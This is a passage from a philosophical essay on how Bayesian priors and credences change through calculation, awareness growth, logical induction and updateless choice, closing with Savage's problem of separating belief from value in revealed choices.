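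### Learning that a theory entails a known fact

The puzzle about old evidence left open the separate question of how a person's confidence in a theory H should change when she discovers that it entails a fact E she already knew. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber proposed treating this discovery as ordinary learning. The new evidence is the proposition "H entails E", which she can doubt before doing the calculation and conditionalize on afterwards.

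Garber makes room for the doubt by treating "H entails E" as a simple sentence with no internal structure, so the laws of probability do not force its credence to be 0 or 1. He also requires that anyone certain of both H and "H entails E" be certain of E. He then shows that a coherent person can be certain of E but unsure whether H entails it, and can become more confident in H when she learns that it does.

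Suppose an astronomer has long known that a star dims at irregular intervals. Her hypothesis H is that two planets, pulling on each other in a particular way, cause the dimming. She gives H a credence of 0.3, and gives the remaining 0.7 to the only other explanation she has thought of, dark spots on the star. She does not yet know whether H entails the exact pattern on record. She thinks it 0.6 likely that it does if H is true, since a true account should fit the facts, and 0.2 likely if H is false, since a false account would fit them only by luck. Her credence in the entailment is

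0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

When she proves that H entails the pattern, her credence in H rises to 0.18 / 0.32, or 0.5625. If she had proved that it doesn't, her credence would have fallen to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 0.176. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely she thought each one, is 0.3, her original credence. Huttegger's condition on learning from evidence therefore holds here too, even though she only calculated.

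The result depends on the figures 0.6 and 0.2. If she had thought the entailment equally likely whether or not H was true, proving it would have left her confidence at 0.3. Garber shows that discovering an entailment can raise a person's confidence, which is weaker than showing that it should. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, in the same volume, set out to add to Garber's treatment and described the problem as one of newly explaining common knowledge. An astronomer is also unlikely to have the two figures before she begins. If she makes them up when someone asks how much the proof changed her confidence, she can choose them to justify whatever she now believes.

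Garber's condition also does little to ensure that his simple sentence means "entails". The sentence "H and E are both true" meets the condition, since anyone certain of it is certain of E, but learning it would raise the probability of H to 1. The sentence "either H is false or E is true" also meets the condition, but someone who knows E is already certain of it, so learning it would change nothing.

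The proposal also leaves the synchronic problem of old evidence unsolved, because the day after her proof the astronomer is certain of both the entailment and the pattern. A colleague who designed the hypothesis to fit the pattern knew the entailment from the start, so there was never a moment when he learned it. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with exposing flaws in Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution. Garber's reasoners must still be certain of every truth that a truth table could in principle verify.

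### When a new possibility comes to mind

The next morning, the astronomer considers for the first time that a fault in the telescope's clock could have produced the irregular pattern. She gives this explanation a credence of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 between her old explanations in the same ratio as before, so her credence in H falls to 0.8 × 0.5625, or 0.45.

| Stage | Planets (H) | Dark spots | Clock fault |
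|---|---|---|---|
| Before the calculation | 0.3 | 0.7 | not considered |
| After the calculation | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | not considered |
| After the new idea | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

If a prior is what someone believes before the next observation comes in, all three figures qualify as her prior for H, because she made no observations between the first and the last. Her choice of prior affects what she will believe after the next observation. If that observation is three times as likely under H as under any other explanation, it would raise 0.3 to 0.56, 0.45 to 0.71 and 0.5625 to 0.79. She should use 0.45, since it takes the most into account, but it already reflects an evening of mathematics and a thought she had at breakfast. The 0.3 came first, but it rested on years of astronomy, and she set it when her list of explanations was too short.

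The functional account of ur-priors has the same problem. It says that a single function, applied to her evidence at each time, should return her credences at that time. If only observations count as evidence, she had the same evidence at all three stages but three different credences, so no function fits. If her proof also counts as evidence, a function can fit the first two stages. The third stage is harder because she had no credence at all in a clock fault until breakfast. Treating this as a credence of 0 would not help, since conditionalizing cannot raise a credence of 0.

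Philosophers call this kind of change awareness growth. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* distinguishes two forms of it. In an expansion, a person thinks of a possibility that was not part of any she had considered, as the astronomer did. In a refinement, she divides an old possibility into finer ones. For example, she might realize that two arrangements of planets would fit her hypothesis.

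The astronomer followed reverse Bayesianism, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, when awareness grows and nothing else changes, the ratios between the old credences should stay the same. The ratio of her credence in planets to her credence in spots was 9 to 7 before breakfast and stayed 9 to 7 afterward. The rule is called "reverse" because it runs conditionalization backwards. If she became certain that the clock was working, she would divide her 0.45 credence in planets by 0.8 and return to 0.5625. The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get, so she chose the 0.2 herself.

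Even the part about ratios has counterexamples. One version of the rule applies to a person's simplest propositions, those not built up out of others. Pettigrew repeats a case from Anna Mahtani in which a guest staying with his friend Bob hears someone singing in the shower. The guest gives a credence of 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to the singer being Bob. Since Bob is a tenant, he also gives 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to him that there may be another tenant. His credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" were equal, so the rule requires them to stay equal. He must therefore give 0 to the other tenant, even though he has just realized that this tenant might be the singer.

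Another version avoids this result by applying the rule only to a set of possibilities that exclude each other, such as Bob and the landlord. Pettigrew objects to this version with the example of someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives 1/3 each to her being liberal, centrist and conservative. This person then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals, and may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4. This makes Jan twice as likely to be liberal as conservative, though the two were equally likely before. The person defends the change by saying that this is how he would have set his priors if he had known about all four positions from the outset.

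One could object that the two kinds of liberal are subcategories and should share the 1/3 that liberals already had. Pettigrew answers that a position's level in a political classification doesn't indicate how common it is, and that getting one's own position recognized as a main category can be a political achievement. This seems right, but awkwardly, the person's starting credences now depend on how somebody happened to divide up the options. A longer list of conservative positions would have shifted them toward the conservative positions instead.

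### Why the usual arguments give less guidance

Pettigrew examines whether six arguments for conditionalization also settle how beliefs should change when awareness grows. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but when he applies them to new possibilities, they support three different rules, ranging from no constraint at all to one he thinks is too strict.

Some of the arguments compare plans for updating by their expected results, calculated from a person's credences before she learns anything. By this standard, the best plan is to conditionalize. She can't evaluate plans for responding to new ideas this way, because she would have to consider the ideas, and then she would already have them. Pettigrew notes that she could still be disposed to respond in a certain way without knowing it. But her present possibilities don't specify which ideas will occur to her in which circumstances,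 so her credences don't determine an expected value for any such disposition. These arguments therefore permit any response to a new idea.

Other arguments show that a person exposes herself to sure losses, or to needless inaccuracy, unless her present credences are an average of those she might come to have. This requirement also applies when she thinks of new ideas, but it constrains her very little. Suppose she has credence 1/2 that Jan is on the political left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. She would lower her credence in the left to 5/12 if she thought of dividing it into socialists and communists, and raise it to 7/12 if she thought of dividing the right into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither response has any rationale, but they average to 1/2, so the requirement permits both. An observer who sees only one change can always suppose that some other possible response would have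 balanced it.

The remaining arguments use a person's old credences to judge which new ones are best. If she has only refined her possibilities and has learned nothing about the world, her old credences come out best. She would then have to keep her credence in liberals at 1/3, which rules out the response that Pettigrew found reasonable. These arguments don't apply after an expansion, because her old credences covered only part of what she now thinks possible, and she can't use them to calculate an expectation over the rest.

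Pettigrew's explanation is that the last group of arguments assumes the old credences still have authority. On his view, when the evidence permits more than one rational prior, a person's own prior has authority over her only because it is hers: "I inhabit these credences; I see the world through them". An illness, a bereavement or a new idea can make her look at her credences as she might look at someone else's. After that, nothing requires her to readopt them. Usually only some of her credences lose their authority. For example, someone who has just thought of a fourth political position will reconsider Jan's politics but keep her opinion about how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

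She may even have to reconsider. If she has a credence of 1/3 in each of three positions, she would pay £1 for a bet on each that returns £3 if it wins. If Jan holds one of the three positions, she breaks even. If Jan turns out to be a leftist, a possibility she had overlooked, she loses £3. Once she sees that she can lose but cannot gain, she has a reason to change her credences, though this does not determine what the new ones should be.

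If Pettigrew is right, some of a person's later beliefs do not follow from her earlier ones by any rule. She chooses them afresh, and more than one choice may be reasonable. For example, if she had no opinion about ordoliberals until someone mentioned them, then when she thinks "this is how I would have set my priors", she is using her present judgement to decide what a better-informed beginner would have thought, not uncovering an old prior. Philosophers who hold that each body of evidence permits only one rational state of opinion avoid this problem, but only because on their view her earlier credences never mattered.

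### Credences as prices

Logical induction is the most developed mathematical account of how credences should change while a reasoner thinks. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven claims. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can exploit it.

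This relaxes the demand that a person avoid guaranteed losses. A logical inductor can make any number of losing bets like the logic student's on Peirce's Law. It only has to avoid a pattern of mistakes that some efficient program could detect and profit from forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program could meet this standard, and that any program that meets it has several good properties. The price of each claim eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high. The settled prices are coherent probabilities. The reasoner also learns patterns faster than the prover can confirm them. If a quick program generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G.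 H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures after checking enough of the earlier ones.

A logical inductor's present prices also come to match what it expects its later prices to be, much as the astronomer's 0.3 was a weighted average of 0.5625 and 0.176. This property alone would allow a reasoner to assign 0.5 to a claim while being sure that she will end up certain of the wrong answer. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later opinions, except for paradoxical claims about those opinions.

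These results describe what happens in the limit and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly the market approaches that limit are poor. Because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad days, the market would still meet the criterion if one replaced the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers. So the first day's prices, which are the natural candidate for such a reasoner's prior, can be anything.

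Enough thinking would erase the starting point's influence on opinions about claims that the theorem prover eventually proves or refutes, but it need not do so for other claims. The known algorithm goes through the trading programs in an arbitrary order, and the programs it reaches early have the most influence on early prices. Whatever the order, every logical inductor's price for a claim ends up at 1 if the prover proves it and 0 if the prover refutes it. If the prover can never settle the claim, the price ends up strictly between 0 and 1, and two logical inductors may end up at different values.

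People have limited time, so they cannot count on even the first of these results. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently, has no way to select what to think about, and may not make good use of old evidence, the problem Garber worked on. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can improve by thinking even if it has never been coherent, but it does not describe how anyone thinks.

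### Priors relative to a stage

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a reason why any real reasoner has to work in stages. They write about the design of AI systems, but their argument also applies to people because it is about the reasoner's size. The ideal Bayesian's list of possibilities has to include a complete and accurate description of the world. A reasoner who is part of the world is smaller than it and cannot hold even one such description in her head. If every description on her list is false in some respect, crossing them off will never leave the true one. She has to revise the list itself, and conditionalization has no step for that.

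Radical probabilism is a form of Bayesianism that accepts changes in belief without new observations. Richard Jeffrey, who named it, insisted that he was a Bayesian and rejected definitions of the term that would have excluded him. He held that a person can reasonably change her credences without learning any proposition for certain, as when a listener more or less recognizes Olivier's voice. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* defends this view and connects it with logical induction. On this view, a reasoner must avoid changes whose direction she could have predicted and patterns of change that someone could exploit, but she doesn't have to derive each new belief state from a fixed prior.

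Demski suggests that a reasoner like this has a sequence of belief states, some of them "relatively prior to others". The astronomer's 0.3 is prior to her 0.5625, which is prior to her 0.45. None of them is the prior in an absolute sense, just as an event can only be earlier relative to another event.

A state can be prior in this sense without coming first in time. Suppose the astronomer finds a mistake in her proof and no longer knows whether H entails the pattern. She should undo the effect of the calculation but keep the idea about the clock, which puts H at 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. She has never held this state before, and it comes last, but it leaves out a step that her two previous states included. To say which of her states is prior to which, she has to know what each one takes into account, and people rarely keep track of that.

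A more orthodox Bayesian can reply that a single prior may still account for all the stages, even if the astronomer never held it. By the superconditioning theorem, almost any change of credence could have come from conditionalizing on something. So we can look for a prior that includes the clock fault from the start and yields her final credences once she learns of the entailment. If she would have given the entailment a probability of 0.2 given a clock fault, that prior is 0.214 for planets, 0.5 for spots and 0.286 for the clock. Conditionalizing on the entailment then gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. Leaving out the clock and rescaling the prior gives the 0.3 and 0.7 she began with.

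Constructing this prior can test her reasoning. If she would have become more confident in H whether her calculation succeeded or failed, no prior could account for both responses, and she would know her reasoning was flawed. But she can't learn from the construction what she believed at the start. The figure of 0.214 depends on how likely the entailment would have been given a clock fault, and she had no opinion about that. If we set that probability at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the prior for planets that leads to the same final credences is 0.265. Nothing in her history favours one figure over the other, and she can't use either to decide what to do when she thinks of a fourth explanation.

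One could instead appeal to the prior that a logically omniscient version of the astronomer would have. That prior gives "H entails E" a credence of 1 from the beginning, so by its standard her evening's work corrected a mistake. It might determine what she ought to believe in the end, but she could find out what follows from it only by doing the calculations, and by then she would have gone through the stages it was supposed to replace. In the meantime, if she wants to follow the policy that looked best from her prior, she has to decide which stage she means, and the best policy may differ between stages.

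## Decisions that depend on which stage counts as the prior

In most decisions, a reasoner acts on what she believes now, so she doesn't need to know which of her earlier states was her prior. She does need to know this for updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best from her prior, even after learning things that make it look worse.

### Paying after the coin has landed

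The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor that never lies and reliably predicts people's choices has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks a woman for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay the $100 on tails. She first learned of the game after the toss, and she will never meet the predictor again.

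Before the toss, her credence in tails would have been 0.5. If she values each dollar equally, the policy of paying was then worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that she knows the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. A reasoner who conditionalizes and then picks the best act will refuse. An updateless reasoner will pay.

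Nesov points out that anyone who heard about the game in advance would want to commit to paying, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. The updateless reasoner acts as if she had signed. A commenter on his essay gives an everyday version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each, and a neighbour buys one on a woman's behalf while she is out. It loses, and he asks her for the $100. Many people would feel that they owed it to him, but this is weaker evidence for paying the predictor than it first appears, because they would also have to go on living next door to him, and it isn't clear that he would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

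Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure but no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she draws a low card, she is tempted to show it because she would then lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses 25 cents. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too, even though showing one would save her 25 cents in that round.

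In these cases, the right stage seems obviously to be the moment before the toss or the deal. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 essay responding to Nesov, asks where the two 0.5s in Nesov's calculation come from. For a coin, a reasonable answer is that there was a time when the reasoner had no information favouring either side. It is harder to find such a time for a mathematical fact.

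### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov soon replaced the coin with a digit of pi, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because some distant digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been odd. If p is the woman's credence that the digit is even, the policy of paying is worth

$10,000 × (1 − p) − $100 × p = $10,000 − $10,100 × p

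This is positive when p is below 10,000 / 10,100, or about 0.99. She works on the digit for an evening, and partial calculations gradually raise her credence that it is even.

| Stage | Credence that the digit is even | Value of the paying policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before calculating | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| After a rough calculation | 0.98 | $102 |
| After a better one | 0.995 | −$49.50 |
| After a proof | 1 | −$100 |

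She should pay if the choice is judged from either of the first two stages, and refuse if it is judged from either of the last two. The turning point also depends on the stakes. With a prize of $1,000, it would be about 0.91, and the rough calculation would be enough for her to refuse.

She can't avoid the conflict by deciding at the start to pay except when her calculations indicate an even digit. The predictor asks for money only when the digit is even, and her calculations will then almost always indicate that it is. Her policy would therefore amount to refusing, and the predictor would treat her as someone who refuses. Judged from a credence of 0.5, the best policy is to pay whatever her calculations show, even if they prove the digit is even.

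*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) derives this uncomfortable result from a demand for consistency. In its example, an AI has to write a program to face the predictor in its place. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At a credence of 0.5, the AI should accept, so the program must pay even when the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To be consistent in this way, a reasoner would need a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical claims and would have to use it forever. One commenter asked whether anyone had found a way to avoid choosing an arbitrary moment at which to fix the prior.

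Each obvious choice of prior fails for a person. At the earliest stages of her life, she had no credence about the digits of pi because she had never heard of it. A logically omniscient version of her would be certain of every digit, so it would never pay. If she uses her latest stage, she is no longer choosing updatelessly. That leaves the stages in between, and she needs a reason to prefer one.

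The example has another weakness. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what she would have done in a logically impossible case, where the same digit is even. Nesov suggests that the predictor could find the step in her decision procedure that computes the digit's parity and replace its output. A commenter asks how this would work if the fact were that 0 is even, which is connected to almost everything she knows about numbers, and argues that "what you would do if the digit were even" has no objective answer. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) reports an attempt to construct a logical prior that ran into the same problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes such counterfactuals as "not yet mathematically well-defined". The commenter also suggests a repair, in which the predictor works out what she would do if someone told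 her that the digit was even. That question has an answer whether the digit is odd or even, and her stages still conflict.

### Thin logical priors

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes the conflict as a change in what the reasoner cares about. Before she knows the digit, she gives weight to what happens in worlds where it is odd, and will give up $100 in the even worlds to gain $10,000 in the odd ones. After the proof that it is even, she gives the odd worlds no weight. Her choices change as they would if her utility function had changed, so her earlier self has a reason to bind her later self, just as she would if she expected her goals to change.

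With coins, she can avoid this by fixing a prior over possible worlds and using it to choose a policy, which specifies what to do after each observation. She still acts on what she sees, but it doesn't affect which policy she chooses. It isn't clear how to do the same with mathematical facts. A bounded reasoner has to compute her prior, and the longer she spends computing it, the more mathematical facts it reflects.

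Benson-Tilsen therefore asks for a "thin" prior, one that she could compute more and more precisely without adding new mathematical facts to it. The prior would also have to contain enough knowledge of what different policies lead to for her to compare them, and let her policy use calculations she does later. These demands are hard to meet together. Working out that paying is worth $4,950 takes arithmetic, so the prior can't exclude all mathematics. It has to include the fact that half of 9,900 is 4,950 and leave out the distant digit of pi, although both are logical truths. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some facts will be built in from the start, because only facts learned later set her earlier and later selves against each other, but someone then has to decide which facts to build in.

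Logical induction, the market of trading programs, does not provide a thin prior. On day 10, its price for a claim about the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi will be around 0.5 at best. By day 10¹⁰⁰, the price will be close to 0 or 1, even if nobody has added the digit as evidence, because the traders will have computed it. We also cannot recover what the price would have been if their calculations had come out differently.

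Another option is what Benson-Tilsen calls a thin prior. The reasoner computes a limited state of belief once and uses it to make every later decision, including which calculations to do next. Her stages would not conflict, because she would judge every choice by what she believed at one moment, but she would still have to choose that moment. Benson-Tilsen concedes that what makes a thin prior good may depend partly on subjective human judgement. If so, she can't choose a prior by mathematics alone.

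### Commitments and new possibilities

Even a perfect thin prior would not help with possibilities that the reasoner has never thought of. Demski and Garrabrant write that updateless choice "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way to handle awareness growth. Macé and colleagues mainly worry that future AI systems might make disastrous commitments before thinking of everything relevant, but their definitions apply to any agent with limited awareness.

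A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to her plan. Sometimes she can't, for instance if she discovers in the middle of a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned. An open-minded agent replaces her prior with the credences she should have had at the outset if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the policy that is best by that revised prior, among those that fit what she has already done.

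The main example is a game of Chicken. A predictor chooses first whether to dare or swerve, already knowing how Alice would respond to each move. Alice sees the predictor's move before choosing her own. Her utility is −10 if both dare, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares after the predictor swerves. A normal predictor dares if Alice would swerve in response, and swerves if she wouldn't. As long as Alice has thought only of normal predictors, she does best with a policy of always daring, because the predictor will foresee it and swerve, and she will get 0.

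But then the predictor dares. This makes Alice think, for the first time, of a "crazy" predictor who dares no matter what she would do. If her revised prior gives this type a probability of c, then

value of always daring = −10 × c

value of swerving when the predictor dares = −1

The two are equal when c is 0.1. With a revised prior of 0.2, always daring is worth −2, so she should swerve. With a revised prior of 0.05, it is worth −0.5, so she should dare, even though the predictor has already dared and she will crash.

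Alice judges the whole policy from a revised prior, which is different from conditionalizing on the predictor's move. If she conditionalized and then picked the best act, she would swerve whatever c was, because −1 is better than −10. Normal predictors would know this and always dare against her. By judging the whole policy, she can still deter them from daring, provided she thinks crazy predictors are rare enough.

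If she doesn't, normal predictors can exploit her open-mindedness. Suppose that on thinking of crazy predictors she would assign them probability 0.2. A normal predictor who foresees this will dare in order to put the idea in her head, and she will swerve and get −1. If she had been closed-minded, the same predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. They favor following the policy, because if Alice really endorses 0.2, she must think that a fully aware person in her place would have accepted the risk of exploitation from the beginning. That seems right, but the argument depends entirely on the 0.2, and they deliberately leave open how she should arrive at it.

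### Bad priors

A prior can lead an updateless reasoner astray even if it leaves nothing out. In the discussion of Nesov's puzzle, a commenter imagines a contrary predictor who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original one. Suppose an updateless reasoner's prior gives 0.4 to the existence of the contrary predictor and 0.6 to the original. Refusing is then worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000, and paying is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970, so the best policy is to refuse. Now suppose she learns, before any coin has been tossed, that only the original predictor exists. A reasoner who conditionalized and could sign a contract at this point would commit to paying, which is now worth $4,950. She will not. The contrary predictor, if it had existed, would have rewarded her for refusing in exactly this situation, and because her prior still gives that possibility 0.4, no evidence will ever change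 her policy.

One can reply that her refusal is no mistake, because it was best according to her prior, and her prior was her best description of the world. But the original puzzle is persuasive partly because it stipulates a fair coin, so readers assume the prior is a good one. A bounded reasoner has no such guarantee, and while she is unsure which prior she ought to use, it makes sense for her to let what she learns about that question affect her choices. This argument for open-mindedness would apply even if she never thought of a new possibility.

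However, open-mindedness does not remove the trade-off. If her choices respond to new information, she can adapt to the facts, but other people can influence her by controlling what she learns, as the normal predictor did with Alice. Ignoring new information prevents this manipulation but leaves her early errors uncorrected. She could look for a rule that lets in only safe information. But if she has to examine the information to apply the rule, her choice already depends on it. Otherwise, the rule can only be as good as the prior she used to choose it.

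Relying on an early prior can do serious harm. Suppose two drivers are each in a hurry to commit before the other does, and after a few seconds' thought each assigns a probability of 0.05 to the other daring. With Alice's payoffs for a crash and for swerving, both calculate that daring is worth −0.5 and swerving is worth −1, so both commit to daring and they crash. Either might have avoided the crash by thinking for another minute, but each was afraid that the other would use that minute to commit first.

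### The prior she would endorse now

Under open-minded updatelessness, Alice uses the prior she should have had by her current standards. She may be able to discover part of it. Suppose she already accepts a principle of indifference, which divides credence equally among the types of predictor she knows of. Her revised prior for crazy predictors is then 0.5, and if she says 0.2 she has misapplied her own standards. Macé and colleagues find it attractive for an agent to have general principles like this that apply to any list of possibilities, but they expect her to revise the principles as she reflects.

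Few people have principles precise enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.2, and Alice's decision depends on which she picks. She can give reasons for a figure, such as how often she has met reckless drivers, but past a certain point nothing in her history or present standards makes one figure right and the other wrong. She is then choosing a prior, even if she feels she is remembering one she already had.

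There is even less to discover in the case of pi. The woman may have reasoned flawlessly at every stage of her evening. Her standards of evidence determine how confident she should be at each stage, but not which stage should govern whether she pays.

If she leaves that decision until the predictor has asked for the money, she can save $100 by deciding that her real prior was 0.995. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this and predicted that she would refuse, so she would not have received the $10,000 if the digit had been odd. To benefit from being updateless, she has to choose a stage before she knows which answer would suit her, and she has to judge which stage would be best using whatever beliefs she has at the time.

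## What behaviour reveals about priors and values

A person's behaviour may reveal her prior even if she can't state it. If she will pay $30, but not $31, for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, an observer can put her credence in rain at about 0.3. Calculating backwards from belief to prior requires figures that people often can't give, but an observer might infer those figures, and also what people value, from their choices.

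### From choices to numbers

Such an observer wants to know both a person's probabilities and her utilities. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from the bets she would accept, but *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that they in effect assumed they already knew what money was worth to her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from choices among lotteries, like the traveller's lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, but they assumed the probabilities were known. Leonard Savage then derived both together, from choices alone, in a 1954 book.

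*David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) summarises Savage's method. An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and the observer knows how the person ranks all possible acts. Savage requires her ranking to obey several axioms, the most famous of which is the sure-thing principle. Suppose two holiday plans have the same outcome if there is an airline strike. Replacing that outcome with another, the same for both plans, should not reverse her preference between them.

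Savage then turns to bets. If a person prefers $100 to nothing, and would rather win $100 if it rains than if the home team wins, Savage concludes that she finds rain more likely than a home win. Another axiom requires her to bet the same way if the prize is instead $10 or a fur coat. Together, her bets rank all events by likelihood.

To get numbers from a ranking, Savage also requires states that the agent can divide as finely as necessary. For example, ten tosses of a coin she considers fair have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on a list of 307 of those sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 308 than on rain, her credence in rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses would narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery with known chances, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method yields her utilities. Savage's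 theorem thus gives one probability function and one utility function, which is unique except for its scale.

Some people's choices fit no probability function. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportion. Karni and colleagues report that people in experiments commonly prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, but also prefer betting on "yellow or green" to betting on "red or green". The first preference requires a credence in yellow below 1/3, and the second requires one above 1/3.

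### Prizes worth more in one state than another

Even when her choices obey every axiom, Savage's result depends on a further assumption, that a given prize is worth the same to her in every state. Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays 3 units of some good if it rains and a ticket that pays 1 unit if it stays dry. Suppose also that within either state, each extra unit is worth as much to her as the last. Several accounts of her fit:

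| Credence in rain | Value of a unit in rain | Value of a unit when dry | Expected utility of either ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.25 |

Savage's method selects the first row. But she might think rain is as likely as not and have little use for the good when it rains, for example if the units were tickets to an open-air pool.

Watching her make more bets of this kind won't settle the matter. Each state contributes to an act's expected utility only through her probability for that state multiplied by the utility of what she gets there. An observer can therefore swap her probabilities for any others that give every state some chance, provided he adjusts the utilities in each state to compensate:

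new utility in a state = old utility in that state × old probability / new probability

Every product of probability and utility stays the same, and so does every choice. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls this the identification problem and traces a common misunderstanding of it. The axioms can require a person to rank prizes the same way in every state and take the same risks with them, and her choices can show whether she does. If she does, an account that gives each prize the same utility in every state will fit her choices, but it may not be the true one. For example, she could prefer three units to two whatever the weather and still care less about the difference when it rains.

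In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that even the rule "assume constant utilities" can yield two different priors for one person. In their example, a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. Suppose that someone's bets in dollars indicate a credence of 1/3 in each exchange rate, if an observer assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in all three states. A yen buys fewer dollars in the third state than in the first, so if the observer instead assumes that a yen has constant value, her bets in yen indicate credences of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Both sets of bets are consistent. To choose between the two priors, the observer has to know a fact about her values, namely which currency she values equally in every state.

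The game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation that he believes she has an even chance of surviving. Someone offers him a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a coin lands heads. He may well choose the bet on her survival, because money without her would be "somehow worthless", in the words that Karni and colleagues quote. Savage's method then gives him a credence above 0.5 in her survival. Savage granted that the problem was serious but said, in a remark that Tsakas quotes, that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

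Savage also defended his method by describing the consequences more fully. The husband's prize is then "$100 and my wife is dead" or "$100 and my wife is alive", and each can have a constant value. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, objects that Savage's method would then need the husband to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields "$100 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. The defence also rules out saying that the value of money depends on the state, which economists who study insurance routinely say.

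Baccelli works out how wrong an observer could be. In every version of his example, a dollar is worth one unit of utility to the husband if his wife lives, and only his reaction to her death varies.

| If she dies | Worth of $x to him then | His credence that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | Different rankings of events at different stakes |
| He renounces worldly goods | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
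| Nothing matters to him | The same for every x | 1/2 | A credence of 0 |
| He enjoys money half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | A credence of 1/3 |

The cautious husband breaks one of Savage's axioms, as a comparison of two bets shows. One is on his wife's death, and the other is on an event that has a 0.1 chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of $9, the first is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and the second is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. He seems to change his mind about which event is likelier when only the prize has changed. The husband who renounces worldly goods breaks another axiom, so an observer would notice a problem with both men. The last two husbands obey all the axioms, so an observer could not tell from their bets that the figures of 0 and 1/3 are wrong.

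Baccelli concludes that choices of this kind firmly support only one conclusion about belief, that someone who cares what she wins in an event gives that event a credence above 0. The superconditioning theorem allowed an equally weak conclusion about a person's prior from her present credences. This hardly matters for predicting what someone will do, because the products of probability and utility are enough. But in Baccelli's version the husband is a surgeon, and his wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation, so she needs to know the probability he assigns, separate from his utilities.

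### Separating belief from value

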